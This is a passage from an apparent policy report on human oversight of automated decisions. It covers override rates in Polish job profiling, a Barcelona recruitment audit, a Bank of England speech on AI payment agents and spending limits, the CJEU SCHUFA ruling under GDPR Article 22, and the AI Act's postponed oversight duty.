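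The Polish example shows why a low override rate may have more to do with managers than with the software. From 2014 to 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers were allowed to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited it for fear of scrutiny from above. A test with planted errors would not show whether an adviser missed a mistake or saw it and was afraid to act. An auditor could find out by letting advisers mark doubtful results anonymously, then comparing the marks with their overrides.

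Reviewers who override a system may not make its decisions fairer. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias, and others from an AI that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. Where reviewers behave this way, a high override rate would not be evidence that they protect applicants from discrimination.

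Where reviewers rely heavily on a system's advice, the EDPS wants organisations to presume that the system operates autonomously and to design oversight accordingly. This is a practical reason to run full-delegation tests on systems that officially only advise. The EDPS does not present the presumption as an interpretation of the law.

### People who choose what the software sees

Humans sometimes influence the result before the software produces its output. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited records from Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, covering about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022.

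The process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords. The analyst then runs a search on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, which returns a list of profiles. The analyst chooses a shortlist from these profiles, and the employer decides whom to hire.

Overall, women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, 7.43 percent of women reached a shortlist, compared with 9.45 percent of men. For full-time jobs, the figures were 9.00 and 11.87 percent. In both cases, the women's rate was less than 80 percent of the men's, which is a common warning sign of discrimination in the United States but not a legal limit in Spain. For part-time jobs, women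 did slightly better than men.

An auditor who tested only TalentClue's search could miss disparities that arise when analysts choose keywords or pick from the results. In real estate and architecture, women made up 27.0 percent of matched candidates but only 14.6 percent of shortlisted candidates. This drop is the strongest sign of human influence, because analysts draw up the shortlist after the platform returns its results.

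This still does not prove that the analysts caused the drop. The records contain no information on skills or experience, so the women and men may have differed in ways that mattered for the jobs. Galdón-Clavell concludes that the data cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. The records also contain nobody aged 55 or over, a group that makes up 15.6 percent of the city's workforce. Search practices or employers' requirements could have excluded these people, or someone may simply have removed them from the dataset.

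The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, although the audit found no record of anyone retraining the software or trying to close the gap. Shortlisting rates for both groups roughly halved over the same period, so the smaller gap may reflect more competition for places rather than fairer treatment.

An override rate would capture little of what the analysts do, since they write the search before the platform produces anything to override. A full-delegation scenario for this agency would therefore have to specify how searches would be written without analysts. The software might search for the exact words in the employer's advertisement, or a language model might choose the keywords, and the two methods could produce very different lists. The agency kept no record of past keywords or filters, so an auditor could not rerun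 the old searches to see how much the analysts' wording had mattered.

### When nobody can check every action

Some organisations may never have a reviewer for each decision. In *Agents of change*, a 2026 speech at a European Central Bank forum, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden argued that having "a human in the loop for all agent actions" was unlikely to be realistic. She was referring to AI agents that trade in financial markets or make payments for customers.

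Such agents were still rare. According to Breeden, trading firms used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, and shoppers used agents mainly for recommendations and made the purchases themselves. But companies were working to automate the purchases too. Breeden suggested in the speech that regulators might need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. Seers (2026) reported for Reuters that this could mark a change of approach for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing rules were enough.

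Breeden raised the possibility of controls that limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. Such controls don't require anyone to read each order, but they work only after the trouble is visible, and they would not help a single customer whose agent bought the wrong thing. An auditor of a payment agent would therefore compare full delegation with controls the firm could operate, such as spending limits and a stop button, rather than with careful human checks of every payment, which may never exist.

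### When the law treats a reviewed decision as automated

Organisations cannot settle the legal question just by naming a person as the decision-maker. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union reads this as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person does not invoke it.

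There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Each exception requires safeguards for the person. Under the contract and consent exceptions, these include at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

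The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase the parts she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to reveal how it weighted the information. It argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection. The German credit agency SCHUFA would be able to avoid the rules by describing its score as preparation for the lender's decision, and the lender would be unable to explain the score because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

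The ruling makes a reviewer's actual influence relevant, but it sets no override rate below which a decision counts as automated. A record showing that a bank almost never departs from low scores would be useful evidence. Because the case involved two separate companies, it does not directly settle how the law treats a benefits office whose caseworkers routinely approve the output of the office's own software. The court's concern about evasion could still apply there.

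The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi later welcomed a draft compromise among member states that omitted the change.

The EU's AI Act instead regulates the conditions for oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, monitor their operation and remain aware of automation bias. Requiring only awareness of that bias may not be enough, because the clinicians who misinterpreted the model's lack of output had confirmed beforehand that they understood what it meant.

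The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the oversight duty, partly because technical standards were late. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems in use before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.
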